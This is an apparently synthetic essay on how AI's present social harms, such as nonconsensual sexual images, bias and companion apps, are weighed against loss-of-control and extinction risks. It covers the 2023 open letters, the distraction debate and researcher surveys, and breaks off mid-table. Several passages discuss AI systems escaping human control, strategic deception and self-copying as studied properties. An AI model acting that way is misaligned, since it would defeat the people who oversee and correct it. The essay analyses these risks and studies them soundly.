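# How AI's social harms are ranked against the risks of rapid capability gain

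## The risks compared and the criteria used to rank them

People who study, build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its risks deserve attention first. Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots and image generators that can do many tasks. Some people give priority to the damage these systems already do to individuals and society, while others worry more about what more capable systems might do, such as helping someone kill large numbers of people or escaping human control. Many hold a mixture of the two views.

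*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries, covers a clear example of each kind of risk. The first is that people already use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Researchers have documented many cases, but nobody has good systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

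Efforts to address AI's social harms and the risks of rapid capability gain draw on the same limited money, staff, political attention and legislative time. An evaluator who spends the year testing models for deception cannot spend it auditing hiring software. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public debates risk, asks why we shouldn't care about both, but concedes that there are "issues of resource allocation, of course". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that public bodies have already made such choices. South Korea's AI Safety Institute counts loss of control as part of its job, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

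Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies in their review, but they still had to choose which risks to cover. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition included. They wanted to focus on areas where scientific understanding is weakest and to complement the work of other bodies on broader effects. The choice reflects where they thought their effort would help, so leaving out bias does not imply that it is a smaller problem than loss of control.

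### Kinds of harm and kinds of risk

Social harm is damage to groups, institutions or relations between people, such as discrimination, job loss or the spread of false information. Psychological harm is damage to a person's mental health, judgement or relationships, such as delusion, dependence or isolation. Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, raise concerns about psychological harm. They have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of them show increased loneliness and less contact with other people. Lonely people may also be more likely to download these apps, so we can't conclude from this pattern alone that the apps are the cause. One act can do both kinds of harm. A fake sexual image hurts the person in it, and if enough people fear being the next target, it also affects who is willing to speak in public. Dehumanisation, treating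 or seeing people as less than persons, can accompany either kind of harm.

A capability trajectory is how fast and in what direction AI systems' abilities are growing, as opposed to what they can do today. The trajectory isn't itself a harm, so people who give it priority are ranking the harms they expect from more capable future systems. Their ranking therefore depends on a forecast, which is very uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems start to speed up AI research.

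Catastrophic risk is the risk of a harm above some very high threshold, and each author chooses that threshold. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and set the threshold at outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. They note that an earlier forecasting tournament used 800 million deaths. An event that killed 5 million people would count as a catastrophe in the survey but not in the tournament, so a probability of "catastrophe" means very little unless the threshold is known.

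Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk. It covers only human extinction and humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, give this risk special weight because, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains, such an event could prevent future generations from being born. A person can take catastrophic risk seriously and still think extinction too unlikely to plan for.

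### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Many writers call the present harms "near-term" and the extreme ones "long-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that both labels are inaccurate. Bias, inequality and discrimination will be with us for the foreseeable future, and failures to control AI may do significant harm within a decade, if they have not begun to already. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 considered an even shorter period, the five years to late 2030. On average, they gave each of 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions.

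The words also carry an insult and a compliment. "Near-term" suggests that the people concerned are short-sighted, and "long-term" that they see far.

A deeper problem is that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine several differences. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, identify four: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. These can vary independently. For example, today's fairly simple scoring systems might entrench an inequality for generations, a distant effect of a present capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the labels lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data in which experts did not expect it soon. Dafoe and Russell replied that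 Bostrom's argument never depended on it coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the dispute over dates hid a larger disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now.

The two sets of risks may be causally linked. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If this is right, some work on present harms is also work on extreme ones. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of likelihood to later research, so the possible link is a reason to be cautious about labeling risks as either "present" or "extreme", but it does not yet help to set a budget.

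### Nine criteria

Probability is the chance that a harm occurs within a stated period. Severity is how bad it would be. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, place several AI risks on a risk matrix, a chart with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Bias and discrimination score extremely high for likelihood and lower for impact. AI that escapes control and causes human extinction scores low for likelihood and very high for impact. Sætra and Danaher stress that their placements are tentative, but the example shows that the order of risks can depend on whether they are ranked by likelihood or by impact.

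The number of people affected is easy to confuse with severity. Suppose, for illustration, that companion apps had 30 million users and made one in a hundred of them seriously lonelier. That would be 300,000 people, each suffering something far milder than death. The apps would rank near the bottom by severity per person but higher by the number of people affected.

Reversibility concerns whether anyone can undo the damage. An official can overturn a wrong decision about someone's benefits, but a developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which others can copy and run) cannot recall them. Loss of control would be worse than either, because people would have lost the means of correction. Some present harms are also very hard to reverse, such as the wide spread of a fake sexual image.

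Time left to act is how long remains before a remedy would come too late. If a safeguard takes three years to legislate and the ability it guards against arrives in two, the work needed to begin a year ago. A late law against fake intimate images still protects others, though it comes too late for the people already harmed. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

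Strength of evidence is separate from probability, though people often confuse the two. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies on eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself. They rated six properties "weakly plausible", one "speculative" and one, a system's awareness of its own situation, "weakly implausible". These grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence. "Weakly plausible" means that supporting studies exist but have serious flaws, such as artificial test conditions. It does not mean "unlikely". The studies covered systems only up to mid-2025.

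Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. Prunkl and Whittlestone give it as their main reason for studying the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, which had received little attention from researchers of either present harms or superintelligence. Tractability is how much of a problem additional effort would solve. When the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, his point was at least partly about tractability, since we can't work productively on overpopulation there when we have never set foot on the planet.

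The last criterion is who bears the harm. A biased hiring tool might affect fewer people than a faulty spam filter, but harm people whom employers already turn away. Bristow and colleagues think this criterion explains a real part of the dispute. Researchers focused on future AI tend to count everyone's interests alike, including those of people not yet born, while researchers focused on social harms tend to give extra weight to people who are already worst off. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the hiring tool and still rank it differently.

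### Expected harm and where the formula fails

The standard way to combine likelihood and impact is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

A risk's expected harm is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and adding the results. For example, a hypothetical risk with a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected toll of 900 deaths, while one with a 0.1% chance of killing 1 million has an expected toll of 1,000. If the second risk's probability were 0.01%, its expected toll would be only 100 deaths, and if it were 1%, the toll would be 10,000. A small change in a low probability can therefore reverse the ranking. This is why *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* treats doubts about the likelihood of AI catastrophe as relevant well beyond AI, since they may strengthen the case for spending on poverty, global health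 or climate change instead.

Official guidance similarly bases effort on likelihood and impact, but neither of the two texts considered here has a formula for turning them into a budget. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST tells organisations to prioritise policies and resources by the assessed level of risk and the potential impact. Saeri and colleagues attribute a stricter rule to ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, under which organisations rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and spend in proportion to expected harm. The standard itself, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), is less strict. It lists likelihood and magnitude first among the factors to consider, followed by others such as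 timing, existing controls and confidence in the analysis, and it says that choosing a remedy involves weighing benefits against cost and effort.

Both bodies also wrote for organisations that manage their own risks, which is easier than ranking risks for a whole society. NIST advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system when either severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the risk, so it does not rank present harm against catastrophe.

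Both factors in the formula are hard to estimate for AI. Probability is easiest to estimate from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before, and loss of control has none. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, and that this is a particular problem when the consequences are severe. Expert surveys rely on judgement instead. Saeri and colleagues state that their percentages summarise what a panel believes and are not calibrated frequencies. There is more evidence on present harms, but less than one might expect, since little systematic data exists even on fake intimate images.

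Uuk and colleagues argue that the most realistic test of a system's ability to escape control might be too dangerous to run, so the evidence may stay weak even if the danger is real. They conclude that regulators should adjust the evidence they demand to the type of risk. This is a fair point, but it could keep a risk that nobody can responsibly test on the list however the feasible tests turn out. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and readers who doubt that campaign may want a firmer limit on how far regulators can relax their demands for evidence.

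Severity has no common unit, so there is no obvious way to decide how many wrongful refusals of credit equal one death, or how much lost privacy equals a rigged election. Saeri and colleagues had to put unlike harms on one five-point scale, and their top level places more than 1 million deaths beside more than $100 billion in losses. They do not claim that the two are equal, which would price a death at $100,000, and they warn that the entries at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest, for example, that a lasting authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Comparing these harms requires some scale, but whoever writes it settles part of the ranking before any expert answers.

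### Three questions that people run together

People who disagree about priorities often switch between three questions: which risk is larger, which most deserves additional effort, and which should get the most attention in public debate.

The expected-harm formula is meant to measure the size of a risk. How much good one more grant, inspector or day of committee time would do also depends on how neglected and tractable the risk is. A funder could believe that loss of control is a much larger risk than fake sexual images and still pay for a service that gets such images taken down, because the service would work and nobody else will fund it. Likewise, someone who thinks extinction is improbable might want a few more people working to prevent it if hardly anyone is.

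Which risks should lead public debate depends on the effects of debating them. Sætra and Danaher separate the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk, by which they mean the consequences of debating it at all. Some critics oppose talk of extinction because they think it benefits the companies that build AI, so a better estimate of the probability of extinction would not answer their objection.

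In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, a single group of experts ranked the same risk very differently depending on the question. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but 8th when the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them. The method may explain part of the gap, since experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose their top concerns from the full list. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the experts may have cared about something the severity scale did not capture.

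## The 2023 open letters and the distraction argument

In the spring of 2023, two statements turned a disagreement among specialists into a public quarrel. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a pause if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, oversight of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures,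 including those of Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Elon Musk.

The institute asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all the jobs and develop minds that might replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. Propaganda and job loss are social harms that existing systems can contribute to, while replacement and loss of control depend on more capable ones. The institute did not explicitly rank present harms below future ones, but its main remedy, a pause on training stronger models, addressed the future. A pause leaves every existing model on the market, so it does little for someone whom a hiring tool has already rejected.

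Some of the first objections came from researchers whose work the letter cites in its support. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and its authors replied on 31 March on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations", and that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

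"None" is too strong, because the institute had asked for watermarks on synthetic media, which the Stochastic Parrots authors supported and had proposed themselves. It had also objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such large decisions. But the letter does not mention workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbot outputs, or artists whose work companies take without permission.

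The reply also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes a machine look responsible, when the company that built it should be held accountable. It called for the people most affected by AI, such as migrants who face automated border controls, to have a say in setting priorities. Its criterion is who bears the harm, which a forecast of future capabilities does not show. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," the paper's co-author Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

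The Future of Life Institute published its answer the same day. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning" and pointed to the institute's support for NIST's risk framework and the EU's AI Act. It described present harms and the risks of advanced AI as "not mutually exclusive challenges". That shows that one organisation can support work on both, but the letter may still have affected what everyone else paid attention to.

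The second statement was a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories wanted reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but asked for no particular policy. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and said the statement was brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, counted bias and misinformation among the urgent risks and said that societies can manage several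 risks at once.

In July four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, gave the most detailed reply. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that some research on extinction should continue, but objected to the phrase "global priority". They argued that making extinction one of society's highest priorities necessarily takes attention and resources from biased decisions and from AI's effects on workers, privacy and cybersecurity. They also claimed that giving priority to extinction may weaken efforts against known harms, but that giving priority to known harms does not weaken efforts against extinction, because reducing present dangers, such as AI that manipulates its users, also removes some of the routes to a later catastrophe.

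### The argument in steps

Critics often state the distraction argument in a single sentence, but it needs four premises:

1. Both kinds of work need some resource that is limited, such as public attention, grant money or legislators' time.
2. Warnings about extinction increase the amount of that resource that goes to extinction risk.
3. The increase comes at the expense of work on present harms.
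4. The resource would have done more good there.

If all four are true, the warnings do damage by distracting people from present harms.

The distraction argument assumes that money and time are limited, which few people would deny. It also assumes that spending more of them on extinction risk leaves less for present harms, which is harder to establish. A newspaper reader who spends ten minutes on AI extinction might otherwise have spent them on football, and a warning about one danger of AI might make people more alert to the others. Finally, the argument assumes that the money and time would have done more good elsewhere. Critics argue for this claim least often, but the argument fails without it. If loss of control deserves more money than it gets, moving money towards it corrects a mistake in priorities rather than creating a distraction.

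Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument differently. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment; lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation; lets companies frame public debate around future risks; and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. The argument is valid, so the only issue is whether the premises are true.

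For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. They conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported", but accept that some distraction is possible. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, one of the distraction argument's targets. He and his co-authors use public events that anyone can check as examples, but they were free to choose which events to use.

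Their reconstruction also leaves out the simplest version of the distraction argument, which is that attention and money are limited regardless of what companies and politicians intend. Richards and colleagues rely mainly on this version.

### Public attention

Before the 2023 letters, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already worried that stories of superintelligence, though important, may distract people from the pressing issues of the day. One interviewee, a humanities scholar, observed that such scenarios are easy to talk about because writers like Bostrom describe them so vividly, which is not evidence that they pose the greatest risk. Richards and colleagues add that people take cues from one another about what to pay attention to, so a society's attention tends to concentrate on a few subjects.

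Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one study. Study 1 had 3,000 people in the United States, Study 2 had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Study 3 had 4,800 in the United States.

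One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences between the groups would come from content, not writing style.

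They then measured "capability", a rating of how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it; "likelihood", the chance of the outcome within ten years; and "impact", how significant the outcome would be if it happened. They separated likelihood from impact after Study 1 because they realised that the capability question might mix the two.

The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value indicates how surprising a result would be if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if none were true.

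| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
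| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they raised it. In Study 3, people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely. They rated the two about equal in impact.

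The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments, and it narrowly misses the 5% threshold after correction. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce it. Its coefficient and uncorrected p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so Study 3 could not have detected a fall that occurred only among British participants.

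The distraction argument is also about relative priority, and these results do not rule out that part of it. In Study 1, the headlines raised concern about existential risks by 0.28 points and concern about immediate risks by 0.18, so the gap between them narrowed slightly. Someone who divides a fixed budget in proportion to public concern would then move a little of it towards extinction risk. The difference is small, and the article reports no test of whether it could be due to chance.

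A larger limitation is that stories in the experiments didn't compete for space, as they do in a newspaper. The control group read nothing, so participants who read about extinction didn't lose a chance to read about bias. An editor with limited space who runs a story on extinction may drop one on a faulty benefits system. The experiments measure how headlines affect readers, so they can't detect distraction caused by editors' choices about what to publish. They also involve five headlines, while the real debate has gone on for years.

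The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes well beyond what Hoes and Gilardi measured. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The essay usefully points out that Hoes had called extinction warnings "sci-fi doom" on social media, so any bias she had was probably against the people her result helps.

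The essay's title describes a real possibility, since one worry often reinforces another. Someone who worries about police violence will often worry about fabricated evidence too, because both are reasons to trust the police less. Similarly, a person who hears that companies cannot reliably control their most advanced models may start to doubt those companies' hiring tools.

Search data from outside the laboratory point in a similar direction. Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald, who in 2023 examined public policy, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants, and a parallel with environmentalism. Searches for the advocates and their organisations mostly held steady or rose during and after the surge of interest in extinction that spring. Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, and for most of them could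 not distinguish the effect from zero. For each standard deviation of interest in existential risk, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by about as much.

These estimates are weak evidence. They assume that nothing outside the model drives both kinds of search, and a single news event could easily do so. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure, because people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI. Still, if the letters had sharply reduced interest in present harms, at least some of these figures should have shown it.

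Campaigners who want the public to act on AI may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect human extinction with their own lives. They argue that concern rises more readily when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and report that message tests with 1,063 people support this. If they are right, the extinction framing competes poorly for public attention, which weakens the fear that it will push out everything else. People worried about loss of control would also have something to gain from news coverage of present harms.

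### Money and expertise

Funding is easier to count than attention. The Ford Foundation, a major supporter of AI ethics organisations, gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, five months after DAIR published the reply to the pause letter. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over what period they would spend it.

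So the letters did not cause an immediate collapse in this kind of funding. The grants can't show what would have happened without the letters, and they might have been larger, since many foundations had become interested in AI that year. Foundations also take months or years to change direction, so figures from the same year could miss a slow shift. Organisations that work on bias often have different donors from those that work on extinction, and where they do, a gift to one side takes nothing from the other. Competition is more likely over a shared source such as a government research budget, which the data on private foundation grants doesn't cover.

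Expertise is harder to expand than a grant budget because training a researcher takes years. Richards and colleagues argue that academics have limited time and attention, and they worry about mandatory questionnaires on how a project might contribute to existential risk. They suggest that filling these out could take time away from checking whether results are reproducible or whether a model reinforces social biases.

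Swoboda and colleagues concede a similar conflict inside AI development. Some accounts of present risk emphasize removing biased and toxic material from training data, which would be ineffective according to some accounts of existential risk. A team with one month left before a release may have to choose between these priorities. This is a better example of a trade-off than most that critics give, because it identifies whose time is limited and which task they would drop.

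### Legislation and the influence of companies

Parliamentary time spent on one bill is unavailable for others, and Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year. They also argue that the wrong priority can produce the wrong law. For example, restrictions on releasing AI models openly might help to prevent an uncontrollable system, but they could make it harder to inspect models or to stop a few companies from dominating the market.

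American policymakers continued to address present harms in 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. One reason he gave was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might prove just as disruptive. If talk of catastrophe had dominated the legislative agenda, one would expect the opposite result.

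The evidence from international bodies supports the critics more. At the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables about risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this focus unsurprising, since climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others. That defence works only if other bodies take up the subjects left to them. Bengio and colleagues gave a similar reason for leaving bias and privacy out of the 2026 edition of their report, and it has the same weakness.

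An institution can neglect a harm even when people care about it as much as before. A government that hosts a summit on catastrophic risk may then fund an institute to test for it, hire specialists to run the tests, and ask those specialists for advice on the next law. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, but after a few years the government has far more expertise in catastrophic risk than in bias, while opinion polls on bias have barely moved. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not detect this. In the earlier studies, they asked about petitions and support for AI regulation, but even those questions measure what the public wants, not what officials decide.

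Some critics also suspect companies of deliberately encouraging the shift. *Nature*'s editors wrote in June 2023 that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes and criticises this passage. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote Stochastic Parrots, questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI companies and then warn that AI may destroy humanity.

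Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives already dominate policy discussions in many industries because they have money and power, and that they usually do so by playing down risks, as tobacco and energy companies did. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that AI companies steer debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. According to whistleblowers, OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which suggests that it was not trying to draw attention to danger.

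The comparison with tobacco is good, but the other examples prove less. Google responded to an embarrassment that was already public, so its response is little evidence of what its lobbyists discuss with officials. A company could also hide specific faults in its products while speaking freely about a distant catastrophe that no present customer could sue it for. Someone would need to compare what companies ask for in private meetings with what they say in public about extinction to settle the matter, and neither side does that here. Even clear proof of bad motives would not change the size of the risk, because a self-interested warning can still be correct.

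### Hype and investment

The Stochastic Parrots authors thought that the pause letter advertised the technology it criticised. They argued that the institute exaggerated what language models could do by describing them as minds with "human-competitive intelligence", and that this encouraged people to trust them uncritically. *Nature*'s editors similarly wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment".

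Swoboda and colleagues cite the 2024 AI Index, an annual statistical report, which found that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains the growth better than talk of extinction does. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, months before either letter, and its popularity could have increased both investment and fear. That explanation seems more likely, though the warnings could still have made a smaller contribution.

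They are less convincing when they add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms. Investors in AI companies mostly want products that sell. If warnings of extinction attracted capital, much of it would go to building and deploying more systems, and more people would face the harms that concern the critics.

The institute answered the charge of hype in its FAQs. It said that current systems were already competitive with humans at a wide range of tasks, that it saw no natural barrier to further progress, and that it might be wrong. The disagreement then becomes whether the forecast is accurate. An accurate description of a powerful technology may attract investors as an exaggerated one does, but most people would hesitate to call it hype.

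### Are there two camps?

Many people object that it is a caricature to split the dispute into one side worried about present harms and another worried about extinction. The signatures give some support to both the split and the objection. Richards and colleagues noticed that leading figures in AI ethics were missing from the pause letter and from the Center for AI Safety's statement, and feared that researchers were settling into separate echo chambers. But the pause letter's signatories include Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. Acemoglu also signed, although he had told newspaper readers in 2021 to worry about the harms AI was already causing.

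The letter's footnotes are similarly mixed. The institute supported its claim of profound risks with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but also with the Stochastic Parrots paper, a survey of the ethical and social risks of language models, and a study of their effects on jobs. In this document, at least, people concerned about extinction cited research on social harm, though the Stochastic Parrots authors did not welcome it. A citation is also weak evidence of engagement, because a writer can cite a work for its general mood and ignore its recommendations. Signatures and footnotes show that the division has exceptions, but they don't measure how often the two groups of researchers use or build on each other's findings.

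Hoes and Gilardi found that participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors, which means that people treat them as different subjects. This does not mean that people divide into two groups, since someone can score high on both.

Inconsistent terminology makes the division harder to judge. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on each side use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, shifts from lethal weapons to structural violence in her critique of existential risk, and Bengio has used "catastrophic risk" and "existential threat" as apparent synonyms. So two people may disagree about "existential risk" when one means the death of everyone and the other means a war fought with autonomous weapons.

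After collecting evidence on distraction, Grunewald decided that the debate was not very important. Some people object to talk of extinction because they think the risk is tiny or unknowable, and others defend it because they think the risk is large. Grunewald argued that if they agreed about the risk, they would stop arguing about distraction. Environmentalists may be an example. Few of them complain that climate change distracts from habitat loss, and Grunewald suspects this is because most already accept that climate change is a serious problem.

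The essay by Richards and colleagues supports this reading, since they spend much of it arguing that extinction is very unlikely. They write that a superintelligent system would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have reason to keep us alive until machines could run the entire economy. Reaching that point would take a long time, they argue, and people could intervene at each stage. They compare the risk to an asteroid strike, a real danger on which society spends relatively little because it is so improbable. If they are right about the probability, making the prevention of extinction a global priority would be a waste even if it took nothing away from work on present harms.

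Huw Price, a philosopher who signed the pause letter, disputes this point in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Richards and colleagues object that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. Price answers that the comparison does not apply because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". His principle is a good reason to investigate a risk, and Richards and colleagues agree that some research should continue. But the principle does not settle how much to spend once the investigation is under way.

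Grunewald is probably right that the largest disagreement here is about the size of the risk, but settling it would not end the dispute. Two officials who both gave AI a 1% chance of causing extinction this century could still disagree about how neglected and how tractable the problem is.

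## Surveys of AI researchers and the public

Several groups have surveyed AI researchers and the public about the risk of human extinction from AI, and the answers vary a great deal with the wording. When researchers are asked for the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad, their median answer is 5% or 10%, but about 3% mention such an outcome when asked to name the one thing that most worries them about AI.

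### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the longest series of surveys, which began in 2016 and reached its fourth round in December 2024. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveys people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In the first round, 352 of them considered the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that their median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" effect, such as human extinction, was 5%.

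The third round, in October 2023, had 2,778 participants. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The most general version of the question was how likely AI progress was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put this question to 241 language models and compared their replies with the 1,321 human answers. The researchers' median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

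In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. More than half of the participants thought that false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Every scenario received one of those two ratings from at least a third of participants.

AI Impacts repeated these questions in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main figures.

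| What researchers judged | Result |
|---|---|
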